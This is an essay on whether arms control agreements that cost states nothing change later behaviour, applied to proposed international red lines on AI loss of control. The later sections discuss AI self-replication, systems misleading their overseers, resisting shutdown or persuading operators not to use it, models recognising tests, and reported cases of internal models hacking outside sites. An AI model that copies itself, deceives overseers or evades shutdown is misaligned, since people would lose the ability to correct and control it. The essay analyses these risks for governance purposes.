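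The Antarctic Treaty reserves everything south of 60 degrees south for peaceful purposes. It bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions, but lets armed forces support scientific research, so navies could go on supplying the research stations. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a territorial claim, and no state may make a new one.

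The Antarctic Treaty did not require either superpower to dismantle a weapon. Antarctica was far from any likely battlefield, and ships could reach most of it only in summer. The US Navy had sent about 4,700 men there in 1946–47, partly to train for polar warfare, but it could also train in the Arctic. The Senate approved the treaty by 66 votes to 21, and several opponents complained about giving up American rights to territory rather than about losing bases.

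The ban was probably not strictly costless for every signatory, however. Australian officials worried that Soviet research stations in the territory Australia claimed might become military bases. Argentina, Britain and Chile had promised each other every year since 1949 not to send warships south of 60 degrees, apart from routine visits. These states had little wish to militarise Antarctica but might have responded if a rival did, so they faced a coordination problem. The treaty's main benefit to them was reassurance that their rivals would not militarise it either.

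Inspection provided that reassurance. Article VII lets the original signatories, and later members that do substantial research in Antarctica, appoint observers who may go anywhere on the continent at any time. They may inspect every station, and ships and aircraft where these load or unload, without the host's consent. Members may also observe from the air, and must give notice of their expeditions, stations and any military personnel they send.

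New Zealand made one of the first inspections in 1963, at American stations. American inspectors visited Soviet stations early the next year and have returned to Antarctica every few years since, repeatedly reporting no prohibited military activity. Recent inspections have paid much more attention to fuel spills and waste. This record shows that rivals can operate intrusive inspections for decades when the inspectors have few military secrets to discover. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the treaty offered a great deal of transparency at almost no risk to security. The inspections may not have deterred anyone, since it is hard to see what a state would have gained by cheating.

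The members' regular meetings had a more visible effect. In 1988 they agreed on a convention that would have regulated mining, but Australia and France refused to sign it. Three years later the members banned mining, which some of them had wanted to keep as an option. An agreement that required little sacrifice had led to one that required more, although the sacrifice was economic rather than military. Britain and Argentina both stayed in the treaty after their 1982 war over the Falkland Islands. The war's southernmost operation, at Southern Thule, took place less than one degree north of the treaty area, but neither side had much reason to fight in Antarctica.

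It is harder to say whether the treaty influenced later arms control, because it could have come first without causing the agreements that followed. Jacobson counts twenty arms control agreements that the United States signed between 1959 and 1984, starting with this one, and Roberts begins a history of compliance procedures with it. Later treaties added review conferences every five years, or permanent bodies to discuss suspected violations.

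There is direct evidence that the Antarctic Treaty influenced the Outer Space Treaty. In September 1960 Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that states apply the Antarctic Treaty's principles to space. The 1967 treaty's ban on bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon repeats the Antarctic wording almost exactly. It also opens installations on the Moon to visitors from other states, but only with reasonable notice and if access is reciprocal. It provides for no inspections in orbit, where both superpowers already had secret satellites, and the Soviet Union went on refusing inspections at home. The Antarctic model therefore spread to the Moon, where inspection was equally harmless, but did little to make inspection acceptable where states had secrets to protect.

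Jacobson gives a larger role to the partial test ban of 1963 and calls it a prototype for later nuclear treaties. One of its five articles let a member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. The NPT and the ABM Treaty later used very similar withdrawal clauses.

### Weapons that become unthinkable

An agreement may also change what people are willing to consider. The political scientist Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that this happened with poison gas. At The Hague in 1899, states agreed not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Armies had no such shells in service, so the promise required almost no sacrifice. The American delegate, Alfred Mahan, refused to join. He saw no reason to think gas crueller than a torpedo that sinks a ship at night and drowns its crew.

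Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, so the ban failed to prevent gas warfare. Price argues that it still mattered, because it had singled out gas before armies could get used to it. People debated whether using gas was a crime, while they came to accept many other new weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol then prohibited the use of gas in war. In 1943 President Roosevelt said that the "general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed gas. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975, so it was not following a treaty obligation when it refrained from using gas.

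Fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint in Europe during the Second World War. It explains less in the Pacific. By 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate against American forces, but the United States still did not use gas on Japanese island garrisons. That supports Price's account, though the 1899 declaration may not be the reason for the restraint. Gas caused more than a million casualties in the First World War, and the public might have come to hate it even without the declaration.

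Nina Tannenwald makes a related argument about nuclear weapons in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), which examines American decisions not to use them after 1945. Some leaders resented the stigma, which suggests that they felt constrained by it. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted to break down what he called the "false distinction" between nuclear weapons and others. Price and Tannenwald argue in a 1996 essay that deterrence alone cannot explain why states have not used nuclear weapons, especially against opponents that had none.

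The nuclear taboo, however, is poor evidence that costless agreements change what states do later, because it began to form before any nuclear arms treaty existed. It may also be weaker than it looks. In survey experiments Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2013, many Americans supported a nuclear strike when told it would work better than a conventional one. Leaders may be more cautious than the public. But despite the taboo on chemical weapons, Iraq used gas on a large scale against Iran in the 1980s and Syria used it in its civil war, so a taboo doesn't reliably stop a government that thinks a weapon will help it survive.

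### A free promise about money

Case studies like these can't establish how often agreements change behaviour. The best-known attempt to measure this concerns currency rules. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can accept Article VIII of its charter, which obliges them to let people obtain foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and similar expenses. The promise is voluntary but permanent. The IMF usually waits until a government has removed most or all of its restrictions before urging it to accept, so many governments promise to continue what they are already doing. The test is whether they keep the promise when a crisis makes restrictions tempting again.

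In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) examined 133 countries. After controlling for measured influences such as growth, trade conditions and past policy, she estimated that a country had an 87 per cent chance of imposing restrictions if it had not accepted Article VIII and a 69 per cent chance if it had. This gap of 18 percentage points rose to 27 points two years after a country's last restrictions, but disappeared by the sixth year, when countries rarely reimposed them whether or not they had accepted the article.

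Simmons argues that the promise makes it harder for a government to reverse its policy, because it sets a clear standard, exposes the government to regular reviews, and gives investors and other governments grounds to object. Pressure from the IMF does not seem to explain the result, since countries that borrowed from the IMF were more likely to impose restrictions. Simmons attributes the result to governments' concern for their reputation with investors.

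Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, suspected a selection effect because the countries that signed seemed different to begin with. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before they signed, so they were already behaving like countries that had signed.

Some of the reasons for signing, such as a government's enthusiasm for open markets, are impossible to measure directly. Von Stein's model therefore treats the two decisions together. In simplified form,

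tendency to sign = measured factors + *u*

tendency to restrict = measured factors + *e*

where *u* and *e* stand for everything the data leave out. An enthusiastic government will have a high *u*, because it is keen to sign, and a low *e*, because it dislikes restrictions. An ordinary comparison would then credit the treaty with the effect of that enthusiasm. Von Stein estimates the relationship between *u* and *e* and finds a correlation of −0.53 among signatories, on a scale from −1 to 1. The model uses separate equations for the restrictions of signatories and non-signatories, and compares what each predicts for the same average country. Signing then lowers the chance of restrictions by 13 points in the first year after a country removes them, and by almost nothing after that.

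Von Stein concludes that Article VIII mainly screens countries. Because a government has to do so much before it can sign, investors can infer from its signature that it is serious. The legal promise itself adds little, and it does little to keep the government compliant if the conditions that led it to sign change.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both screen and constrain. Governments that expect consequences for breaking a promise will think harder before making it. Some may also remove restrictions early because they are preparing to sign, so part of the improvement before signing may be an effect of the treaty. Von Stein considers this explanation but doubts it, because restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years after signing.

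Simmons and Hopkins also found a technical fault in von Stein's model. One of its variables marks the years after a country has signed. Only countries that have signed can have this mark, so the variable predicts signature perfectly, and the method can't then produce reliable estimates. When they reran the model with and without the correction for unmeasured factors, the correction lowered the estimated effect by only about 4 points in each of the first two years. Other choices, such as how to account for the time since a country's last restrictions, explained most of the difference from Simmons's original figures.

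They then tried a method called matching. They looked at 66 countries from four years before signing to one year after, and searched 1,634 comparable six-year periods for countries that had behaved in the same way but did not sign. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66. The matched pairs were also similar in wealth, trade, openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade regime, the last two being signs of enthusiasm for open markets.

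| Study | How it deals with selection | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Allows for measured differences | 18 points overall, 27 at the peak |
| Von Stein | Also models unmeasured reasons for signing | 13 points in the first year without restrictions, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Compares similar countries | 17.7 points in the year of signing, 24.2 the year after |

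The matched estimates are very uncertain. The 95 per cent range for the year after signing runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, and the range for the year of signing includes zero. The latter estimate may also partly reflect the IMF's practice of discouraging countries from signing while they still have restrictions. Matching also cannot remove unmeasured differences, which were von Stein's original concern.

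All three studies find that Article VIII had some effect soon after a country opened up. But none shows that a costless promise still restrains a government many years later, when its interests have changed, which is usually when a weapons ban matters most.

### Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold states back?

The NPT, which is much closer to a weapons ban, raises the same problem. Some members never wanted the bomb, and gained access to civilian nuclear technology by promising not to build it. Others may have wanted it but joined under pressure from allies. Both groups have reason to look as if they never wanted it, so we can't tell from membership which countries the treaty restrained.

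The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu studied this question in a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that had been similarly likely to ratify. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

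CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that statistics may be unable to settle the question. Governments hide their interest in the bomb, so two countries that look alike in the data may have very different plans. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that these hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. Their review of 13 statistical studies found that six linked the treaty with less proliferation, while seven had mixed results or found no significant link.

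Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, reran 94 statistical models from 16 studies and added membership of the world trade regime as a possible cause. Membership appeared to have a significant effect on 34 per cent of outcomes that had little or nothing to do with trade rules. Chance alone should produce about 5 per cent under the usual test. Testing a treaty on trade in endangered species gave similarly high rates. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, warn that researchers who neglect long-term trends may credit human rights treaties with improvements they didn't cause. One significant result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though this doesn't show that the NPT failed.

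There is also good evidence of screening. Fuhrmann and Li, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, studied the 109 states that could join regional treaties banning nuclear weapons. States were less likely to ratify if they had military conflicts or nuclear-related resources, which might lead them to want the bomb.

Jeffrey Kaplow's book *Signing Away the Bomb* suggests how the NPT could restrain states even though many of its members were willing to go without the bomb. It argues that states join when they expect others to comply, citing Australia's and Switzerland's ratification decisions as examples. If a country would give up the bomb only if its neighbours did too, the treaty may reassure it enough that it doesn't build one. That would be a real effect, but it wouldn't show that the treaty can restrain a country that wants the bomb whatever its neighbours do.

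American pressure may explain part of the treaty's apparent success. A roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, discusses Nicholas Miller's book on American sanctions against nuclear programmes. Leaders who expect sanctions may never start a programme, so the most effective threats produce few visible cases. The treaty probably made such threats easier to justify, but it might have restrained fewer states without them.

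### How free agreements can do harm

If an agreement that requires no military sacrifice can influence what states do later, it can also do so for the worse, for example by giving false reassurance. Iraq was a member of the NPT through the 1980s, and international inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites. This record helped Iraq look as if it had nothing to hide. After the 1991 war, inspectors discovered a large secret programme, part of it at one of those sites.

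Membership may also earn a violator leniency. *Enforcement* (2022), a chapter of Kaplow's book, finds that violators are less likely to face costly punishment if they belong to more of the non-proliferation regime's agreements. Governments take these memberships as a sign of what a violator wants and whether punishing it would do any good. This leniency may be sensible when a country broke a rule through carelessness, but it also gives a country that plans to cheat a reason to join every agreement that costs it nothing.

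A modest agreement can also take the place of a stronger one. The 1963 test ban ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, which removed much of the pressure for a complete ban. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. A complete ban did not open for signature until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

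However, the 1963 treaty could have displaced a complete ban only if a complete ban was available, and the two governments had already failed to agree on how many inspections it would require each year. Jacobson also points out that the partial ban had some military effect, because neither superpower could test a nuclear-armed missile defence in flight and so neither could fully trust one. The better criticism is that the treaty reduced the pressure to keep negotiating a complete ban.

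Finally, a narrow ban can make whatever it leaves out look legitimate. The 1899 declaration covered gas shells, but at Ypres the German army released chlorine from cylinders, so Germany could argue that it had not broken the text. The argument persuaded few people outside Germany, but officials could use it to defend themselves. The taboo Price describes came from the same declaration, so a ban that requires no military sacrifice can stigmatise a weapon and still give states a way to justify using it.

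### Would this work between great powers?

The IMF results depend on conditions that rival great powers rarely meet. The IMF publishes information on members' restrictions, so investors can quickly see when a government breaks its promise and take their business elsewhere. A secret weapons programme may stay hidden for years, and a rival has no equally important business to withdraw. Simmons also found that governments were much more likely to break the rule if others in their region did. With only two main rivals, a violation by one may be enough to end the other's restraint.

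The NPT results are closer in subject, but they mostly concern states that great powers can pressure. Great powers themselves are much harder to pressure, especially those with a veto in the UN Security Council. There are also too few agreements between major rivals for a similar statistical analysis. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, a study of agreements between adversaries since the First World War, has only 22 cases.

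A great power therefore has to worry mainly about what its rival will do. In the 1961 article that Roberts revisits, the strategist Fred Iklé argued that this worry may not deter cheating. If the honest side merely restores the earlier balance, the cheat is no worse off than before, a position Iklé described as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the honest side must be ready to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race, and people may be unwilling to do that over a ban that never seemed important. Iklé also doubted that world opinion would deter cheating, partly because "memory is so short".

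Domestic law is a more promising way for an agreement to change later behavior, but it works unevenly. Among countries that had accepted Article VIII, Simmons found that a strong rule of law went with much better compliance, while democracy by itself made little difference. Countries with a high rule-of-law score were 45 percentage points less likely to commit a violation than countries with a fairly low one. Congress could use the ABM Treaty against Reagan because it controlled funding and could examine the records. No legislature had similar power over the Soviet scientists working on banned germ weapons. An agreement that requires no military sacrifice from either rival at signing may therefore come to bind one much more tightly than the other.

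## What does it mean to prohibit an AI outcome that nobody intends?

The weapons bans described so far forbid things that a government could decide to do. Losing control of an AI system is different because it happens against the wishes of the people in charge. Supporters of AI red lines find this encouraging because, if no government wants an AI it cannot stop, then even bitter rivals want the same thing and should have to give up nothing to agree to a ban.

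Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has made the best-known version of this argument. "People cooperate when interests are aligned," he told a reporter in Shanghai in July 2025, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. He expected any country that found a good way to stop AI from taking over to share it gladly, because it would not want AI to take over elsewhere.

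The argument can rest on self-interest. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) points out that the Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and that a rogue AI could threaten its rule by causing chaos across the country. The party probably worries less about its own laboratories than about an American company rushing out a dangerous model. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing makes a similar case, suggesting that the two countries see themselves as "co-risk bearers" even while they compete.

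By the strict test used earlier for weapons, a ban on losing control of AI requires states to give up nothing militarily, because planners would not choose to lose control whatever their rival did. But a state can't prevent an accident just by deciding not to have one, whereas it can avoid having a dust torpedo by not building it.

### What the proposed lines forbid

In March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of private conferences. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five red lines. Two cover serious cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction, and the other three concern loss of control more directly. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives two examples of its own, but the campaign does not endorse any specific red line.

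| Subject | Beijing statement, 2024 | Global Call, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and self-improvement | No system should have the ability to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help | No developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation |
| Power | No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly | No example |
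| Deception | No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about the other lines | No example |
| Shutdown | No separate line | No developing systems that people cannot stop immediately if they lose meaningful control |

The Beijing line on power forbids only an action, so a system that could seize power complies if it never tries to, whereas a system breaks the line on copying just by being able to copy itself. The Beijing lines are also written as rules for AI systems, which cannot sign a treaty. The Global Call comes closer to a workable rule because it addresses the people who develop and deploy the systems.

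### Why forbidding an accident changes so little

An outcome ban forbids a result without saying how to avoid it, while a conduct rule requires or forbids particular actions. A law against crashing cars would be an outcome ban, while speed limits and brake inspections are conduct rules. Drivers object to speed limits, but they would seem to give up nothing under a law against crashing, since hardly any of them want to crash.

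Suppose that Arden and Belmar, the two invented rivals, are both developing advanced AI, and that an accident in either country would do 100 points of harm to each of them. Arden can choose among three levels of precaution:

| Arden's precautions | Cost to Arden | Chance of an accident | Expected harm to Arden | Arden's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Basic | 2 | 4% | 4 | 6 |
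| Strict | 7 | 1% | 1 | 8 |

Left to themselves, Arden and Belmar each take basic precautions, because these give them the lowest losses. Each also bears 4 points of expected harm from the other's AI, which raises its total from 6 to 10. If both took strict precautions, each would lose only 9 (8 of its own, plus 1 from its rival's AI). But if Belmar is strict, Arden can cut its losses to 7 by going back to basic precautions.

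This is a prisoners' dilemma, even though both states dread the accident. An outcome ban changes none of the payoffs in the table, so it does not change what either state does. A rule requiring strict precautions would make both better off, but each would be tempted to break it. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expressed a similar worry in September 2026 when he rejected a pause in AI development: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

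The result depends on how much harm the two governments expect. If each would lose 200 points in an accident, Arden's total loss is 10 with basic precautions and 9 with strict ones, so it would choose strict precautions whatever Belmar did. Hinton's argument is therefore strongest for governments that expect a catastrophe. Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, expects the United States and China to reduce AI risks mainly because each thinks this is essential to its own security "regardless of what the other does" (*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, 2026). Governments that think the danger is small, or have different dangers in mind, would not go as far. The Center for American Progress notes that people in China define "loss of control" in many different ways.

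An outcome ban can still have some effect if violators must pay for the harm they cause. Drivers who must compensate their victims have a reason to slow down even without a speed limit. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants AI companies to be liable, and their executives criminally liable, if their systems do significant harm (Aguirre (2026), *Statement*). Liability could work well for moderate accidents, but after a severe loss of control there might be nobody able to pay damages or nobody able to collect them.

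### From a red line to a working rule

A ban on AI self-replication shows how a ban on an outcome becomes a rule about conduct. A treaty binds states, so the ban must first become a duty for governments, which would then impose it on companies and their own armed forces. Governments would give up little by accepting this duty, which mostly settles who is to blame if an AI replicates itself.

Negotiators must then define copying, improvement and approval. Ordinary online services start extra copies of a program when demand rises, and AI agents can start other agents to share a task. Requiring a person to approve every copy would slow much of this work, but a rule that let one general approval cover a million copies would forbid very little. An armed force could also release an AI cyberweapon that spreads by itself and still comply, if an officer approved the spread in advance. The exceptions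 would cover what states wanted to keep, as they did in the weapons bans of the Cold War.

The word "improve" restricts developers more. In the Beijing statement, it includes creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, which is a large part of what AI companies do. In November 2026 Hinton told the American television programme *Firing Line* that AI now writes almost all the code at Anthropic, a leading American developer, and has made its research much faster. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) published a translation, *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026). If a human manager's signature counts as approval and assistance, Anthropic could carry on as before, but a stricter definition would take away one of its main sources of speed.

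A regulator also needs some way of finding out whether a system can copy itself, and of limiting the damage if it does. At this point the line turns into several separate rules:

| Rule | What a developer would have to do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Check whether the system can copy itself to another machine, before release and before wide use inside the company | Delay, and computing power spent on tests |
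| Containment | Keep the system away from its own files and from outside networks | Agents that can do less useful work |
| Shutdown | Know where every copy is running and be able to stop it | An end to publishing powerful models for anyone to download |
| Reporting | Tell a regulator, and perhaps other countries, about unapproved copying | Embarrassment and exposed secrets |
| Limits on training | Stop developing a system that fails the tests | The capability itself |

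A strict shutdown rule in a treaty could burden China much more than the United States. A developer cannot switch off a model that other people have downloaded to their own computers, so the rule would rule out releasing open models. The Center for American Progress describes such models as a centrepiece of China's AI strategy, while the leading American companies keep theirs closed.

The less demanding rules may also be inadequate. Hinton observed that researchers' papers describe AI systems as realising that they are being tested, which would make a good test result less reassuring. He doubts that an off switch would work against a superintelligent AI, because the AI would be able to persuade whoever controls the switch not to use it. If he is right, the only sure way to comply with the Global Call's line on shutdown is not to build such a system. A line that seems to require no sacrifice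 would then require states to give up the most powerful AI they could make.

How much a developer must prove matters just as much. The Beijing scientists wanted developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, by thorough testing, "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". Nobody can yet provide such a proof for a large AI model. Requiring one would therefore stop development, while accepting a company's own test report would hardly slow it.

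Companies have accepted some of these burdens without a treaty. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were using internally had hacked other organisations' sites. Both paused training of new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. But a short pause after a frightening accident is a much smaller burden than a permanent rule, and neither company adopted a formal one.

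### Newer texts contain more conduct rules

Later proposals have moved in this direction. Six months after the Beijing meeting, IDAIS scientists met in Venice and proposed agreements under which national authorities would require companies to register their models and disclose information about them (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). Organisers of the Global Call had asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. In September 2026, with no sign of such an agreement, they joined other groups in making a narrower demand, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The signatories want governments to limit RSI, using a common threshold that outsiders can verify, until developers can do it safely. They also want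 independent audits, incident reports and ways to shut systems down.

Governments have been more cautious. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared the same week with the names of leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. It combines an outcome, that AI must remain under human control, with calls for mandatory testing before deployment and shared reporting of serious incidents, but it does not call for limits on training. Neither the United States nor China was on the original list, and Aguirre reports that the day after the call was released, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

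On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, went a little further in Paris. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits them and several companies to a common framework for evaluating advanced models for loss of control and other risks, and to publishing results that are not sensitive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the American government did not. The testing and reporting rules have therefore attracted more support than limits on training, as we would expect if the weak form of the sceptics' claim were true.

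The scientists have also changed their emphasis. The statement IDAIS issued in London in 2026 dealt mainly with criminals and other non-state groups using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and mentioned loss of control as one of the broader challenges ahead (Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026)). Governments may find it easier to cooperate against non-state groups, because most of the restrictions would not fall on the governments themselves.

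### How the superpowers handled accidents

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. Neither wanted to start a war by accident. Because a simple promise not to do so would have been worthless, they agreed on rules of conduct.

Under the Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971, each side promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Each also had to warn the other immediately if an accident might lead to a nuclear explosion and a risk of war, or if its missile warning systems detected unidentified objects that created the same risk. Each had to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory towards the other.

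The duty to improve safeguards was almost no burden, because each government had to do only what it thought necessary and nobody could inspect the result. The warnings could have been a greater burden, because a government might have had to admit a humiliating failure, and its rival could learn from a launch notice when to watch a test.

Neither side is publicly known to have used the agreement to report an accident that might have led to a nuclear explosion, so we cannot tell whether either would report one in time. The launch notices have a better record. A 1988 agreement extended them to all launches of intercontinental and submarine-based ballistic missiles, and Russia said it would keep sending them after it suspended its participation in New START in 2023.

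The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required more change. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other by cutting across each other's paths and aiming their guns, and aircraft flew low over ships. An American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967, and a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea a year later after flying close to an American aircraft carrier. The agreement required captains to stay well clear of each other, banned mock attacks, and set out signals for announcing manoeuvres. The two navies also agreed to meet every year to review complaints.

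Harassment had some military use because it disrupted exercises and let crews study the other side's equipment at close range. The navies gave up some of these benefits but kept what they valued most. The United States refused to set a fixed minimum distance between ships, and the agreement did not cover submerged submarines.

Serious incidents became much less common after 1972, and the annual meetings continued through most of the later crises. Better political relations may explain some of the early improvement, but relations were poor again by 1980 and harassment did not return to its old level. The agreement worked less well when a government wanted a confrontation. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to challenge their right to sail through Soviet waters.

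States negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months of the explosion at the Chernobyl power station on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Under the convention, a member must immediately tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and any country at risk about an accident that could send significant radiation across a border. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then keep supplying information.

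Members of the convention gave up some secrecy, but they don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, their most secret equipment. All five recognised nuclear powers said they would report these voluntarily. Japan informed the IAEA on the first day of the Fukushima disaster in 2011. In 2017, however, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive form of the metal ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was responsible. The levels in Europe were harmless, so the convention might not have required Russia to report the release even if it came from an accident there.

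A duty to report could be especially useful for AI. Xiao Qian, Sun's colleague at Tsinghua, warns that governments may struggle to tell a malfunctioning AI from a deliberate attack. If an escaped American system began breaking into Chinese computers, Beijing would have good reason to suspect Washington, and an early warning might prevent retaliation. The Center for American Progress proposed an "AI red phone" for such emergencies. But the precedents suggest that rivals agree to warn each other about accidents much more readily than they accept shared standards for preventing them.

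### Always and never

Preventing accidents can make a weapon less ready for war. Military planners want a nuclear weapon always to work when the national leadership orders its use, and never to explode otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma. Each extra lock makes an unauthorised explosion less likely, but it could also fail or delay a launch in wartime.

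The danger of accidents was real. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina, and the two hydrogen bombs it was carrying fell to the ground. One went through most of its arming steps, and a government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented an explosion.

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that crews could not arm them without a code from higher command. Many officers feared that a Soviet attack would destroy their communications and keep the code from reaching them. The navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War, since a submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio and its weapons are hard to steal. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the air force had set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to a row of zeros so that nothing would delay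 a launch. The air force denies it. If Blair was right, the air force followed a rule about locks but defeated its purpose.

Safer designs could also reduce performance. American laboratories developed an explosive for warheads that is very unlikely to go off in a fire or a crash, but it weighs more than the older kind for the same power. The navy chose the older explosive for the W88, a warhead for its Trident submarine missiles, because the safer one would have reduced the missiles' range or load. In 1990 an expert panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell criticised the safety of this design and urged a review.

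The armed forces did sometimes give up readiness. For years the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. It ended these flights in 1968 after one bomber crashed in Greenland and scattered radioactive material over the ice. No treaty required this, and the American government made most of its safety improvements for its own reasons, as Sheehan expects governments to do with AI. But it tended to stop where its commanders thought the military loss was too great. AI works very differently from nuclear weapons, so this history doesn't settle whether safer AI is also weaker in war.

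The coded locks also provide a test of Hinton's prediction that countries would share whatever keeps AI under control. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described American safeguards in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. But when China asked for help with coded locks in the 1990s, the United States reportedly refused because it feared revealing too much about its own weapons. Sheehan sees the same difficulty with AI, because learning how to test for a dangerous ability can be close to learning how to build it. He would share a technique that made a rival's model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. The Center for American Progress goes further, arguing that the United States should publish its research on controlling AI even if China publishes nothing, because an uncontrollable Chinese model would endanger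 Americans too.

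## Does keeping AI under control mean giving up military advantage?

American commanders resisted some nuclear safety measures because they expected to lose readiness or range. Whether they would resist controls on AI for similar reasons depends on coupling, the degree to which the features that make an AI system militarily useful also raise the risk of losing control of it. If coupling is weak, engineers can remove most of the danger with little loss of military usefulness, but if it is strong, any rule strict enough to prevent a loss of control also removes capabilities the armed forces want.

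### Which useful features are also dangerous?

Coupling varies greatly between features. The ratings below are judgements of how much military value would remain with a safeguard in place, because nobody has measured this directly.

| Feature | Main military use | Possible safeguard | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without approval | Drones that are jammed or outnumber their operators | A person approves each attack | Moderate |
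| Speed beyond human review | Stopping missiles and cyberattacks | A delay while a person checks | Strong, but for few tasks |
| Cyber offence | Spying and sabotage | Less training in hacking, or fewer users | Strong |
| Long independent tasks | Logistics, planning, intelligence | Regular reviews | Weak to moderate |
| Persistence when cut off | Submarines, drones, software that spreads | A shutdown signal or time limit | Moderate for vehicles, strong for software |
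| AI that improves AI | Better versions of everything above | People direct and check the research | Very strong |

A drone that needs permission for every attack can't strike once the enemy jams its radio link, and an army that needs one operator per drone can't use them in very large numbers. The Pentagon wants large numbers, and it plans to bring its scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027. The command's mission includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). That takes cheap machines that can destroy expensive ones, and it doesn't require giving up the ability to recall them. Commanders could keep much of the benefit of autonomy by approving each mission in advance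 and limiting its area, duration and targets. A simple drone within those limits might still kill the wrong people, but it could not copy itself or plan to avoid a shutdown.

The Pentagon has nevertheless fought limits on autonomy set by others. In February 2026 it demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. Pentagon officials said they planned neither use, but they declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, and Anthropic sued. The dispute is good evidence that the Pentagon valued its freedom to choose, but weaker evidence that it wanted weapons without human control. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs similarly wanted to keep the option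 of putting small nuclear weapons in orbit, although nobody could clearly explain why.

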